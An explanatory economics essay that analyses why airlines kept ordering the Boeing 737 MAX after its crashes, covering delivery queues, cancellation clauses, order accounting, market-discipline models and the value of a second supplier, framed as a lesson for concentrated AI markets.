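# Why airlines stayed with Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, and what it suggests about safety in concentrated AI markets

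## How airlines buy jets, and what went wrong at Boeing

Airlines that want jets with more than about 150 seats can buy from almost no one but Boeing, an American company, and Airbus, a European one. *Boeing’s market cap takes a $9 billion hit* (Daniel, 2024) puts their combined share of the commercial aircraft market at roughly 90 percent. Economists call a market with two dominant sellers a duopoly. Much of the competition is over single-aisle jets, which fly shorter routes. Airbus sells the A320neo family and Boeing sells the 737 MAX. The A320 and 737 lines make up nearly half of all passenger jets in service, according to *Airbus is about to eclipse a record that Boeing held for decades* (Palazzo, 2025).

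Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a panel blew out of a third in January 2024. Few airlines moved their orders to Airbus. Their reasons matter for other markets in which a few companies sell a product that can do great harm. One is the market for the most capable AI models, where the sellers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Two crashes, a grounding and a blowout

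In October 2018, a 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea just after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The following March, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 also crashed just after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing's problems began with how it updated an old aircraft, the 737. Airbus had put new engines on its A320, and airlines wanted them badly because they saved fuel. According to Palazzo, Boeing followed under pressure and fitted more powerful engines to the 737's low-slung frame. It added an automatic flight-control program called MCAS to help manage the higher thrust and keep the aircraft balanced. In both accidents, a faulty sensor reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to bring it back up. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019 and later found that the software had contributed to both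 crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months, and other countries followed at different times.

The blowout had a different cause. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, tore away from an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after take-off. The pilots made an emergency landing, and the FAA temporarily grounded 177 aircraft for inspection. Bank of America analysts quoted by Daniel suspected poor manufacturing and thought a design fault less likely. A design fault would have cost Boeing more to fix, but this is only partly reassuring for an airline with jets on order, since careless factory work could affect any aircraft not yet delivered.

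### From letter of intent to delivery slot

An order often begins with a letter of intent or a memorandum of understanding, in which a buyer announces a plan to order without the commitment of a firm contract. The lessor Air Lease, which buys aircraft and rents them to airlines, signed a memorandum for 32 MAX jets in February 2022, and Boeing (2022) announced the definitive purchase agreement that April.

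The firm contracts are mostly confidential, but a few have come out through courts and securities filings. *Aircraft Purchase Fleet Ltd v Compagnia Aerea Italiana Spa* (Phillips, 2018), an English judgment, describes one that the Italian airline Air One signed with Airbus in October 2005 for thirty A320-family jets. The basic price per jet was about $45.5 million for the airframe and $11.3 million for the engines at January 2004 values, and a formula adjusted both figures until delivery. The buyer owed deposits of 2 percent of a reference price at signing and another 18 percent over the 24 months before the scheduled delivery month. At the 2004 prices, that is roughly $1.1 million per jet at signing and another $10 million in the last two years. An airline that orders years ahead therefore ties up little cash at first, although it is already legally bound to buy.

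Such a contract can be valuable in itself. When Air One's owners sold the airline in 2008, they kept the Airbus contract, whose terms favoured the buyer, and moved it to a new company. That company soon fell behind on its deposits. Airbus could have terminated the contract, but its chief executive offered to postpone deliveries instead. Airbus waited until April 2012, after more defaults, to cancel the aircraft due in 2013 and 2014.

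When a buyer signs a contract and pays the first deposit, it gets a delivery slot, which is a place in the production schedule. These slots can be years away, as in the *Airbus A320 Purchase Agreement* between AVSA, then Airbus's sales company, and New Air Corporation, the start-up that became JetBlue. The contract listed 25 firm aircraft for delivery between 2000 and 2003 and options on 25 more, the last due in 2007. Where the schedule gave only a year, AVSA had to name the quarter 24 months before that year began, and the month 24 months before that quarter began.

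Delivery slots also get pushed back. In July 2022, Delta Air Lines announced an order for 100 of the MAX 10, the largest version (Air Data News, *Delta Air Lines expects deliveries of the Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Delta expected the first in 2025. After the Alaska Airlines blowout, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, guessed that it would take "another year or two beyond that" (Fortune, 2024), which would make the wait from announcement to first delivery about five years.

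### When a buyer may walk away

With lead times like these, much of a contract deals with late delivery. Under the AVSA terms, a jet counted as late once 30 days had passed after its scheduled month, and the seller then owed a fixed sum per day, up to a cap. After six months, the buyer could demand talks on a new date. If the parties had not agreed on one after twelve months, either could terminate the contract for that aircraft, and the seller had to repay the deposits. The seller owed no damages for delays that were not its fault, including those caused by strikes, supplier failures, acts of government and late airworthiness certification, but either party could still terminate after twelve months.

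The one-year term is common. FlightGlobal (2021) described a penalty-free right to cancel after more than a year's delay as typical of aircraft sales contracts, and Bloomberg called it standard in the industry. Air Lease, a lessor, reported in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025) that its agreements with Airbus and Boeing typically let it cancel from one year after the contractual delivery date, "regardless of cause". Terms vary, and one clause in Law Insider's *Unanticipated Delay*, a collection of contract language, lets only the buyer terminate after twelve months but either party after eighteen. The seller's right to terminate could matter to a buyer with an old contract at a low price, because the seller could then offer the delivery slot to someone else at today's price.

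A buyer that cancels before this right begins risks more. Air Lease, which had 269 aircraft on order for delivery through 2029, said that if it failed to complete its purchases, it could lose its deposits and progress payments, harm its relationship with the manufacturers, and owe damages to the airlines to which it had already promised the jets.

None of these delay clauses depends on the seller's safety record. An airline that lost faith in the MAX after the second crash could not use them for that reason and had to wait until the grounding made its own aircraft late enough. Some customers reached that point on 1 October 2019, according to The Air Current (2019). That was less than seven months into the grounding, so presumably their contracts had shorter terms or their jets were already late. Bloomberg credits such terms with removing more than 1,100 MAX jets from Boeing's order book,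 though FlightGlobal said it was unclear how many of the cancellations were free of penalty. A brief grounding like that of January 2024 does not by itself let an airline cancel under these clauses, however bad the workmanship that caused it.

### How to read the order figures

Most of the evidence on whether airlines deserted Boeing comes from the company's own count of orders, and that count needs some care. Boeing's results for 2021, as FlightGlobal (2022) gave them, show the parts:

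| Boeing in 2021 | 737 | 787 | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New (gross) orders | 765 | 21 | 909 |
| Cancellations | 395 | 32 | 430 |
| Accounting adjustments | +25 | −23 | +56 |
| Net orders | 395 | −34 | 535 |

Net orders are a period's new orders minus cancellations. Boeing's figure also includes adjustments under ASC 606, the American accounting standard for revenue from contracts. When Boeing doubts that a sale will go through, for instance because the buyer is short of money, it takes the order out of its backlog even though the contract still stands, and puts it back if the doubts ease. The 787, Boeing's long-haul Dreamliner, had a net loss of 34 orders in 2021, but 23 of these were accounting adjustments for jets that customers hadn't cancelled.

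Even a customer that truly cancels an order may stay with Boeing. Emirates has signalled that it may swap some orders for the 777X, a large and much delayed Boeing jet, for Boeing Dreamliners, Bloomberg reported. Air Lease executives told FlightGlobal that some customers later reinstated MAX orders they had cancelled. Anyone who adds up press releases and monthly order figures can also count a purchase twice, because the two may appear months apart. Boeing recorded an order for 30 MAX jets from the lessor Macquarie AirFinance in July 2025 under an unidentified customer, and Boeing (2025) named the buyer only in September.

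The backlog is the stock of aircraft that customers have ordered and not yet received. It obeys a simple sum:

backlog at year's end = backlog at year's start + net orders − deliveries

A shrinking backlog is weak evidence that airlines are punishing Boeing unless one knows how many aircraft it delivered, because deliveries also reduce the backlog. In 2021 Boeing had 535 net orders and delivered 340 aircraft, so its backlog grew by 195, to 4,250. In 2020 it had net orders of minus 1,194 and delivered 157 aircraft, so its backlog fell by 1,351. Nearly all of that fall was lost or doubtful business, though the pandemic began that year, so safety was hardly the only reason. But the backlog could also fall by 300 in a year when Boeing delivered 500 jets and sold 200, without losing a customer.

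### Why the fear of losing customers should keep a seller careful

Market discipline is the pressure on a seller to keep its product safe because it expects to lose customers, charge less or have more trouble raising money if it does not. The classic account, *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981), considers goods whose quality buyers cannot check before paying. It leaves out courts and regulators to isolate the effect of the threat of lost business. In its model, a seller can cheat by making poor goods and charging the price of good ones. The seller makes a large profit for one period, but then every customer hears of it and nobody buys again.

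Let *R* be the yearly profit of an honest seller, *C* the profit of the single year of cheating, and *r* the interest rate. Honest trade is worth *R*/*r* today, and cheating is worth *C*/(1 + *r*). The seller stays honest if

*R*/*r* > *C*/(1 + *r*)

At an interest rate of 5 percent, the year of cheating would be worth it only if it brought in more than 21 times an honest year's profit. But if competition drives *R* to zero, cheating is always more profitable. Klein and Leffler concluded that the price must be well above cost to ensure quality, so that a seller who cheats would lose future profit.

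Much depends on the assumption that every customer leaves. Klein and Leffler themselves noted that where news travels badly, or buyers forget, cheating gains more and the price has to be higher. They did not work out the case of customers who know everything and stay, but it takes only a little algebra. Suppose that a share *s* of the customers leaves for good, the rest go on paying as before, and the seller returns to honest work. The condition becomes

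*C* − *R* < *s* × *R*/*r*

The left side is the extra profit from cutting corners. At 5 percent, if all customers leave, that extra has to exceed twenty years of honest profit before cheating pays. If a tenth of them leave, two years' profit is enough. If nobody can leave, any saving at all is worth taking. Slow departures do less damage to the threat than few departures: if every customer leaves but only after five years, the bar drops from twenty years' profit to about sixteen. (Managers who expect to be gone by then may of course see it differently.)

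A duopoly has two opposing effects on this condition. Having only one rival should raise *R*, which gives the seller more to lose, but it should also lower *s*, because dissatisfied customers have only one other place to go. We cannot tell from theory alone which effect is larger. The model also treats poor quality as a deliberate choice, but the argument holds even if Boeing's managers did not knowingly trade lives for savings. It requires only that care costs money and that the expected loss of customers affects how much a company spends on it.

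Unhappy customers can also complain instead of leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining to the seller in order to change it "voice". He thought exit was powerful but blunt, because a departing customer tells management little about what is wrong, and he expected voice to matter most where exit is difficult or impossible. *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2021) examined 4 million tweets to or about US airlines and found that voice rises when quality falls. Those customers were mostly individual passengers, whereas an airline with a hundred jets on order can complain directly to the manufacturer's chief executive.

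Accounts of why so few airlines left Boeing differ on what kept *s* small, and on whether it was small at all. One explanation is that airlines could not switch, because Airbus had already sold the jets it could build for years ahead. A second is that they preferred to keep Boeing in business, because Airbus would be a worse supplier to all of them without a rival. A third is that customers did punish Boeing, but slowly, and partly in ways that don't show up in a count of cancelled orders.

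## The view that airlines had nowhere else to go

Within weeks of the second crash, people in the industry were saying that Boeing would keep its customers because hardly anyone else could sell them an equivalent jet. Boeing's managers told investors in April 2019 that they expected no long-term effect on MAX orders. *OEM duopoly* (2019), an article in the trade journal Aviation Strategy, agreed, making the "simple and obvious observation" that "there are only two options". (An OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, here means Boeing or Airbus.) The article mentioned two Chinese jets as a possible third option but said they had little credibility in the West.

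The article relied on a forecast of deliveries up to 2029, in which Airbus and Boeing split the single-aisle market fairly evenly. The forecaster finished it in February 2019, a month before the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The forecast is decent evidence that no third seller was about to enter the market, but it is no evidence on whether airlines would buy less from Boeing because of the crashes.

Bank of America's analysts took the same view on 8 January 2024, three days after the Alaska Airlines blowout. According to Daniel, they expected no material effect on Boeing that year and thought MAX orders were unlikely to suffer, "due to the duopoly nature of the industry". They also noted that commercial aircraft were "in short supply". But they warned that if the MAX kept having problems, passengers might lose confidence in it, which could eventually hurt sales.

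Of the analysts' two reasons, Airbus's lack of spare capacity matters more than the duopoly. A duopoly alone would not protect Boeing, because if Airbus had idle factories, every airline could move to it next year.

### How Boeing could sell every jet even if all buyers preferred Airbus

Suppose that airlines want *D* jets a year, that manufacturer A can build *K_A* of them and that manufacturer B can build *K_B*. Now suppose that every buyer comes to prefer A. A sells all it can make, and the buyers who miss out turn to B. Economists call what is left for B its residual demand. As long as A cannot serve the whole market alone,

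sales of B = the smaller of *K_B* and *D* − *K_A*

Suppose *D* is 1,400, *K_A* is 750 and *K_B* is 600. Then 650 buyers cannot get a jet from A, and B sells all 600 jets it can build, just as it would if nobody minded buying from it. If *D* is only 900, B sells 150. If the two companies had previously split those 900 sales evenly, B would lose two-thirds of its sales.

Buyers think equally badly of B in both cases, but the share of customers who leave (*s* in the earlier condition for honest trade) is zero in the first case and two-thirds in the second. The outcome depends on whether demand exceeds the 1,350 jets that the two companies can build between them. While it does, B loses no sales because of a bad reputation.

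The market of 2026 looks much more like the first case. In the first ten months of the year, Airbus took 1,305 net orders and delivered 621 aircraft, according to Orient Aviation's *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October* (2026). Boeing took 851 and delivered 524, according to HeadTopics' *Boeing livre 524 avions commerciaux sur les dix premiers mois de 2026* (2026). Buyers therefore ordered almost twice as many jets as the two companies delivered. Orders placed in one year are delivered over many years, so they only roughly approximate *D*, but the gap is large.

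The model also implies that Boeing is vulnerable in a slump. Consistent with this, Boeing's cancellations outnumbered its new orders in 2020, when the pandemic sharply reduced air travel. But this is weak evidence for the model, because many airlines that year wanted no new jets from any manufacturer, and the grounding had by then delayed many MAX deliveries long enough for customers to cancel.

### What an airline pays to wait

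Bloomberg Businessweek's *With the 737 Max Grounded, Airbus Can’t Build Planes Fast Enough*, published in February 2020, pointed out that an airline that pulled out of a MAX order had to join the end of a long line at Airbus. It would also lose its upfront payments unless the MAX had been delayed long enough for the contract to release it. An airline that flew only 737s would also lose the savings on training and maintenance that come from having one family of aircraft.

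We can put these costs side by side. Let *p_B* be the price of the 737 and *p_A* the price of an A320neo that arrives *T* years later. Let *w* be the yearly cost of doing without a new jet, and *c* the one-off cost of adding a second aircraft family. Finally, let *h* be what the airline would pay to avoid the 737, whether because it fears another grounding or because its passengers are nervous. Leaving out interest, the airline keeps the 737 if

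*p_B* + *h* < *p_A* + *c* + *w* × *T*

A rough figure for *w* comes from the extra fuel an airline burns when it keeps an old jet flying. *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing* (Divakaruni and Navarro, 2025) estimates that replacing the grounded MAX with other aircraft cost Southwest about $1,202 in extra fuel on a typical flight of 1,040 kilometres with 170 seats. That may be too high. The paper also reports that the MAX burns 0.60 gallons per seat per 100 kilometres and the older 737 burns 0.79, a difference of only about $670 a flight at the fuel price of the time.

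If the jet makes five such flights a day (an assumption for illustration), waiting costs $1.2 million to $2.2 million a year, or $6 million to $11 million per aircraft over five years. If both manufacturers charge the same price and the airline already flies both families, it will keep the 737 unless avoiding it is worth more than the cost of waiting.

This estimate is cautious because it assumes the airline has an old jet to keep flying. An airline that needs the new jet to open routes would lose all the profit from those flights. Fuel has also become much more expensive because the Iran war drove up kerosene prices in 2026, as cash.ch's *Airbus rechnet trotz holprigem Sommer mit Rekordjahr* (2026) reported.

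The same inequality suggests that a loss of trust should reduce Boeing's prices before it reduces its sales. If avoiding the 737 is worth $15 million to an airline and waiting for Airbus would cost it $10 million, the airline will leave at equal prices, but Boeing can keep it with a discount of a little over $5 million. On 600 jets a year, such discounts would cost Boeing about $3 billion without changing the number of orders. In a seller's market, Boeing might forgo a price rise instead of offering a discount, which would be even harder for outsiders to see. Either way, losing its customers' trust would reduce Boeing's yearly profit from honest trade. Boeing could therefore face some market discipline even with full order books.

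### How long the queue was

At the end of 2019, Airbus's A320neo was sold out until 2024 and had a backlog of 6,193 aircraft, according to *As Boeing halts Max output, Airbus can’t build jets fast enough* (Philip, 2019). Two months later, Bloomberg Businessweek also reported that it was sold out until 2024.

Airbus was building about 60 A320-family jets a month, so its backlog of 6,193 was 8.6 years of work. It still had free slots after only four years, presumably because large customers spread their deliveries over many years, which leaves gaps in the later part of the schedule. A new buyer may therefore get its first jet well before the backlog is cleared, but the gaps are less useful to a buyer that wants a hundred jets close together.

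An airline that gave up a MAX at the end of 2019 would thus have waited until about 2024 for a new Airbus, while one that kept its order could hope to receive its MAX soon after the FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. Ryanair, a large European discount airline that flew mostly 737s, said it would discuss an order with Airbus but that the waiting times ruled one out. Fleet commonality was probably not the main obstacle, because Ryanair had already bought the airline Lauda. Aviation Strategy noted that the purchase was partly meant to give Ryanair experience with the A320 and a stronger position in its talks with Boeing. Boeing booked an order from Ryanair for 150 MAX 10s in the third quarter of 2023 (Boeing, 2023).

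Airbus had sold most of these slots before the crisis. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, its net single-aisle orders in 2019 came to a little over 700, about a year's production, while Boeing's came to minus 51. Customers placing new orders that year heavily favoured Airbus. But those who already had MAX jets on order found that earlier buyers had taken the slots they would have needed.

When the door plug blew out in January 2024, Airbus was still running at capacity, as Daniel reported. Its capacity was also lower than before the pandemic. Airbus (2024) aimed to deliver around 770 aircraft that year, 110 fewer than it had planned for 2020.

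By late 2026, both companies had very long queues:

| | Backlog | Aircraft a year | Years to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320neo, December 2019 | 6,193 | 720 (60 a month) | 8.6 |
| Boeing 737 family, October 2026 | 4,654 | 564 (47 a month) | 8.3 |
| Boeing 737 family, October 2026 | 4,654 | 474 (2026 deliveries so far) | 9.8 |
| Airbus, all types, September 2026 | 9,310 | 870 (target for 2026) | 10.7 |
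| Boeing, all types, October 2026 | 6,979 | 629 (2026 deliveries so far) | 11.1 |

The Airbus figures for 2026 come from the company's nine-month results, as reproduced in ATC News' *Airbus reports Nine-Month 2026 results* (2026). The Boeing backlogs come from HeadTopics, which also gave 47 a month as the current 737 production rate, but that rate is still a goal. Boeing's results of 27 October (2026) said the 737 line was progressing "toward stabilized production of 47 per month", and Zonebourse's *Boeing : baisse des livraisons mensuelles mais pic inédit de commandes depuis 1997* (2026) gives early 2027 as the date for reaching it. Boeing delivered 395 MAX jets in the first ten months of 2026, or about 40 a month, so 9.8 years is a better estimate of the queue's length than 8.3.

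Some of those aircraft may never be built. Boeing reported a backlog of "over 6,300" aircraft at the end of September, several hundred fewer than the order count implies. The difference is probably due to the accounting adjustment for doubtful orders.

Across all aircraft types, Boeing's and Airbus's queues are now about equally long, so waiting time no longer gives a buyer with nothing on order much reason to choose Boeing. But an airline with a 737 due in 2028 would have to start again at the back of Airbus's queue if it switched. The delay therefore explains why existing customers stay with Boeing better than it explains why new ones choose it.

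For new customers, the explanation has to be that Airbus has too few delivery slots for everyone. Large lessors' orders fit this explanation. In October 2026, the Irish lessor Avolon ordered 140 MAX jets from Boeing and 75 A320neos from Airbus.

### Why Airbus could not build more

Airbus had good reason to speed up deliveries. In December 2019, Philip quoted a Citi analyst's estimate that each delivery Airbus missed that year would cost it at least €10 million in profit. Yet Airbus had just cut its delivery target for the year from 880 aircraft to 860.

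Airbus's production problems were in the cabins of the A321, the longest version of the A320 family. The A321 had grown from a tenth of demand for the family to 40 percent of sales. Airbus let airlines choose their own layouts, from 240 economy seats for the Indian airline IndiGo to 102 seats in four classes, some with flat beds, for American Airlines. Each layout could require different emergency exits, galleys and toilets. Airbus hired more than 1,000 people for its Hamburg assembly site and added 20 robots, but its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, did not expect production to recover fully until 2021.

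Adding an assembly line takes even longer. Airbus planned to build single-aisle jets in the Toulouse hall where it had assembled the double-decker A380. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, this would add no capacity until the middle of the decade, because Airbus first had to update some of its older A320 plants.

A modest increase in Airbus's production would have done little to help Boeing's customers. Divakaruni and Navarro counted 4,387 MAX orders between 2011 and 2017. If Airbus had built five more jets a month, it would have needed more than seven years to take over a tenth of those orders, or about 440 jets. Early in 2020 it was planning to add seven a month by 2023, but it had already sold the slots up to 2024.

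Even that increase didn't happen on time. Airbus had aimed to build as many as 67 A320-family jets a month by 2023. It delivered 428 in the first nine months of 2026, and FliegerWeb's *Airbus präsentiert Oktoberzahlen* (2026) reports another 55 in October, for an average of 48 a month. Airbus always delivers a lot in December, so the full-year average should be higher. The pandemic set the whole industry back, and after that the limits on production came largely from suppliers.

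Engines were Airbus's worst supply problem. In October 2025 its chief executive, Guillaume Faury, said the industry was "not out of the woods yet" on engines for the A320 (Aviation News, "Airbus reports solid third quarter earnings, cuts A220 production rate target"). In February and April 2026 he blamed Pratt & Whitney, which makes some of those engines, for holding back production. By October, according to cash.ch, he was satisfied that Airbus had enough parts to meet its 2026 targets. To get more engines, Airbus would have had to persuade other companies to expand their factories.

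Large structures also caused problems. Airbus has taken over work from Spirit AeroSystems, a maker of fuselage sections and other big parts, and absorbing that work cost €235 million in the first nine months of 2026. Airbus also found irregularities in the surface protection of stiffening parts in the A321neo. The trade publication The Air Current reported that several hundred aircraft were affected, though Faury said it was not a safety problem.

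On 3 December 2026 Airbus still needed to deliver 160 jets that month to reach its target of 870, according to Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026). Its monthly record was 138, set in December 2019. Airbus expects to build 70 to 75 A320-family jets a month by the end of 2027. Even if it also met its goals for its other models, which run to 2029, and built about 105 aircraft a month in total, its present backlog would take more than seven years to clear.

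Boeing has also had trouble raising production. In October 2023 it planned to build 50 jets a month on the 737 line by 2025 or 2026. Three years later it was struggling to get from 42 a month to 47 because it could not make wings fast enough, Khaleej Times' *Boeing jetliner production challenges weigh on third-quarter results* (2026) reported.

Regulators limited supply too. Boeing (2025) announced that it had agreed with the FAA in October 2025 to raise production from 38 jets a month to 42. In the model, a lower *K_B* reduces Boeing's sales but also makes Boeing more certain of selling every jet it builds, because the same number of leftover buyers compete for fewer aircraft. So the FAA could reduce Boeing's sales at a time when dissatisfied customers could not.

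### Who paid when the MAX stopped flying

The grounding tested how quickly airlines that already flew the MAX could replace it. The economists Divakaruni and Navarro studied Southwest, American and United, the three US airlines that were flying it. They combined flight-tracking records with the US government's 10 percent sample of domestic airline tickets for 2018 and 2019. For each route, they measured the MAX's share of each airline's flying hours before the grounding. They then compared fare changes on routes that had used the MAX with those on routes that had not. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed all of an airline's fares equally.

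In the first nine months after the grounding, at least, the three airlines could not turn to another manufacturer for replacement jets. Only American could add aircraft, and those were Airbus jets it had ordered long before. Otherwise, the airlines had to make more use of the jets they already had.

That hurt some airlines more than others, depending on their fleets. American and United flew many types of aircraft from several manufacturers and had some to spare. Southwest flew only 737s, used them intensively, and operated two-thirds of all US MAX flights. The MAX had supplied about a tenth of the flying hours on the Southwest routes that used it. Average fares on those routes rose by $4.12, or 1.7 percent, while the extra fuel cost only about 82 cents a seat. Divakaruni and Navarro attribute the rest to the shortage of aircraft, which made each remaining jet worth more to the airline. They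 found no clear rise in average fares at American or United. Across the three airlines, the increases fell on mid-priced and expensive tickets, while fares for the cheapest tenth hardly changed.

The size of the Southwest effect is less certain than its direction. When the authors allowed for lasting differences between routes, which gave more weight to comparisons with rivals on the same route, the estimate fell by about half, to $2. They prefer the larger figure, partly because those rivals raised their own fares in response and so are a poor basis for comparison.

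Passengers therefore paid part of the cost of Boeing's failure, including some who flew with other airlines. The study also cites an estimate that Boeing paid $21 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees. The fares do not show whether Southwest gained or lost overall. But if an airline can pass part of the cost of a bad aircraft on to its passengers and recover some of the rest from the manufacturer, it presumably has less reason to pay to switch suppliers. That inference goes beyond the study, which covered only short-term prices and not long-term fleet changes.

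### Whether the queue was the manufacturers' own choice

Aviation Strategy found that the two manufacturers were still discounting heavily to win orders in 2019, although a seller with an eight-year queue could raise its prices until fewer customers wanted to join it. It thought the discounting was sensible because high prices would draw the attention of competition authorities and make the market more attractive to newcomers.

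If that is right, the shortage of delivery slots was partly a result of Airbus and Boeing's choice to sell jets cheaply, years ahead, and accept a long queue. They may also have liked the queue because it brings in deposits and keeps factories busy through a recession. A company that expects recessions will also hesitate to build plants that it can fill only in good years. The companies may not have intended to protect each other from losing angry customers, but keeping order books full for most of a decade has that effect.

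The missed production targets are evidence against a strong version of this objection. Airbus and Boeing both announced production increases, spent money on them and fell short. Companies that wanted to keep jets scarce would be unlikely to announce targets and then miss them at a cost to their own profits. The objection is more convincing over a longer period, because the companies chose how many assembly lines to build and how many engine makers to depend on, and they had made most of those choices before the first MAX crashed. Whatever the cause of the shortage, an airline that wanted to leave Boeing in 2019 had to live with it.

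Even with Airbus "sold out until 2024", an airline that offered enough could have rented an A320neo much sooner, because lessors had some in their fleets and more on order. A few airlines did change supplier. But renting only moves a jet from one airline to another, and the airline that misses out still needs an aircraft. Any one customer could therefore leave Boeing if it was willing to pay, but most of them could not have left together while Airbus had so few jets to spare.

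## The view that airlines preferred to keep Boeing in business

In June 2019, three months after the second crash, an airline group that flew no 737s announced that it wanted 200 of the grounded MAX jets. A full order book at Airbus does not easily explain this. The group had no MAX deposits to lose, and keeping a common fleet gave it a reason to stay with Airbus. The announcement is the best evidence that some airlines bought from Boeing by choice.

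### A letter of intent for 200 grounded jets

International Airlines Group (IAG) owns British Airways, Iberia, Aer Lingus and the Spanish discount airline Vueling. At the Paris Air Show on 18 June 2019, it signed a letter of intent for a mix of MAX 8s and MAX 10s worth more than $24 billion at list prices (Boeing, 2019). Boeing had taken no MAX orders since the Ethiopian Airlines crash, according to FlightGlobal's *IAG signs for 200 Max jets*. Deliveries were to run from 2023 to 2027.

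Airbus had no chance to compete. Its sales chief, Christian Scherer, told reporters two days later that IAG had never sent Airbus a request for proposals, the document that opens bidding for most large aircraft contracts. "Our intent is to bid," he said, as Katz and Jasper (2019) reported in *Airbus Vows to Challenge the Secret Boeing 737 Deal that Stunned the Paris Air Show*. IAG still ordered 14 A321XLRs, a long-range version of the A321, from Airbus at the same show.

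Willie Walsh, IAG's chief executive and a former 737 pilot, gave his reasons the following month in Creedy's *Boeing boost* (2019). He said Airbus had delivered Vueling's A320neos an average of 70 days late, and that airlines needed "at least a healthy duopoly of manufacturers". He denied that "alleged rock bottom prices" had won him over, although IAG had said it negotiated "a substantial discount" (Business Traveller, *IAG signs letter of intent for 200 B737 Max aircraft*, 2019).

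Walsh also said that IAG would "definitely" turn the letter into firm orders, but IAG never placed the order for 200 jets. It attributed this to the pandemic in a circular to shareholders, *Proposed Purchases of 50 Boeing 737 Family Aircraft and 37 Airbus A320neo* (2022). In May 2022 it agreed to buy 50 MAX jets instead. It also bought 59 single-aisle jets from Airbus that year, according to Airbus' *IAG confirms order for an additional 37 A320neo Family aircraft* (2022). In May 2026 it ordered ten more jets from each manufacturer, Le Journal de l'Aviation reported in *International Airlines Group increases Airbus A320neo and Boeing 737 MAX orders* (2026).

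| IAG's single-aisle deals | Boeing | Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Letter of intent for 200 | Order for 14 |
| 2022 | Order for 50, rights to buy 100 more | Orders for 59, rights to buy 50 more |
| May 2026 | 10 more, due in 2028 and 2029 | 10 more, due in 2030 |

More than seven years after the letter, IAG still had no MAX in service. The first 50 are meant for Vueling, which plans to become an all-Boeing airline within six years by replacing its roughly 130 Airbus jets, according to TTG Italia's *Vueling* (2026). But regulators have not yet certified the Recaro seats, and Vueling has delayed its first MAX to 2027, as Economía Digital reported in *Vueling cambia sus planes con Boeing y aplaza hasta 2027 la llegada* (2026).

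The letter is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it did not commit IAG to buying any jets. IAG made its binding commitment 18 months after the FAA had cleared the MAX, and for a quarter as many jets. The smaller order still meant paying for a second aircraft family. IAG's board told shareholders that it thought this change was necessary both "to maintain healthy competition between suppliers" and because single-aisle jets would be scarce until 2028.

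### What a second supplier is worth

While Boeing also sells single-aisle jets, Airbus cannot charge an airline much more than the price of a 737 plus whatever extra the A320neo is worth to that airline. If Boeing stopped making them, the airline's main alternative to paying Airbus's price would be to keep flying its old aircraft. Michael O'Leary, Ryanair's chief executive, told reporters in July 2019 that without a strong competitor to Airbus "the cost of aircraft will just explode". The trade magazine ATW likewise wrote in its *Paris 2019 blog* (2019) that airlines and lessors in general did not want a single-aisle monopoly.

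Old sales records give a rough idea of how much competition saves airlines. Onishi (2016), in *Quantity Discounts and Capital Misallocation in Vertical Relationships*, studied what US airlines paid for new aircraft between 1978 and 1991. Across 388 orders, prices were lower by 11 to 14 percent of the model's average price when another manufacturer offered a similar aircraft, after allowing for differences between models, years, airlines and sellers. This is a correlation from a market with more sellers than today's. If it still held, and a single-aisle jet cost $50 million (an assumption, since prices are secret), competition would save an airline $5.5 million to $7 million per jet.

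Airlines could lose this saving without Boeing going bankrupt, because a Boeing too poor to develop a successor to the 737 would be a weak competitor. Bob Jordan, the head of Southwest, told investors in March 2024 that "we all need Boeing to be stronger" in two, five and ten years' time, according to an NPR story carried by the Oregon public broadcaster OPB (2024).

Airlines' interest in keeping Boeing in business works against market discipline. It gives customers a reason to order from a seller because the seller is in trouble, and managers who expect such orders have less to fear from a scandal. But airlines need Boeing only to be strong enough to compete, and it could lose a good part of its sales and still do so. The wish for two suppliers is therefore a better explanation for why airlines would not abandon Boeing altogether than for why so few of them left.

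### Who pays to keep Boeing competitive

An airline that buys from Boeing to preserve competition bears the whole cost of doing so, while every airline enjoys the lower prices. Suppose that competition saves *d* on each jet and that an airline expects to buy *q* more jets in future. Its order today raises the probability that Boeing will remain a serious competitor by *m*. For the sake of competition alone, the airline should accept extra costs of no more than

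*m* × *d* × *q*

Let *d* be $6 million and *q* be 200, and suppose an order for 200 jets raises the probability by one percentage point. The effect on competition is then worth $12 million to the airline, or $60,000 for each jet it orders. If all airlines together will buy 20,000 jets, the same effect is worth $1.2 billion to them, or $6 million for each jet in the order. An airline acting alone would therefore accept only a hundredth of the extra cost that would be worthwhile for the industry. $60,000 a jet is very unlikely to cover the cost of adding a second aircraft family.

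If these figures are roughly right, IAG must have wanted a benefit that its rivals would not share, possibly bargaining power. A group that flies only Airbus jets cannot easily threaten to buy elsewhere, even when its deliveries are months late. Once it has 737 pilots and mechanics, it can make the two manufacturers compete for every order. Vueling's plan to fly only 737s should limit the cost of using both manufacturers, because each airline in the group could still have a single family of short-haul jets.

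The other possibility is that Boeing kept its customers by offering discounts. Boeing gains more than anyone from its own survival, and it can cut its prices to win the orders it needs. A discount gives an airline a reason to buy from Boeing even if it doesn't care what happens to the rest of the industry.

Onishi explains why a manufacturer would offer its best prices to large customers. Aircraft become cheaper to build as workers gain experience, so a company that wins a big order lowers its future costs and denies its rival the same advantage. In his simplest model, two sellers compete for a large buyer and a small one in each of two periods, and each seller's costs in the second period fall with the number of aircraft it built in the first. The seller that builds more in the first period makes a profit in the second. Both sellers know this, so they compete that future profit away by cutting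 their prices to the large buyer. They compete less for the small buyer because winning that order alone would not put either ahead.

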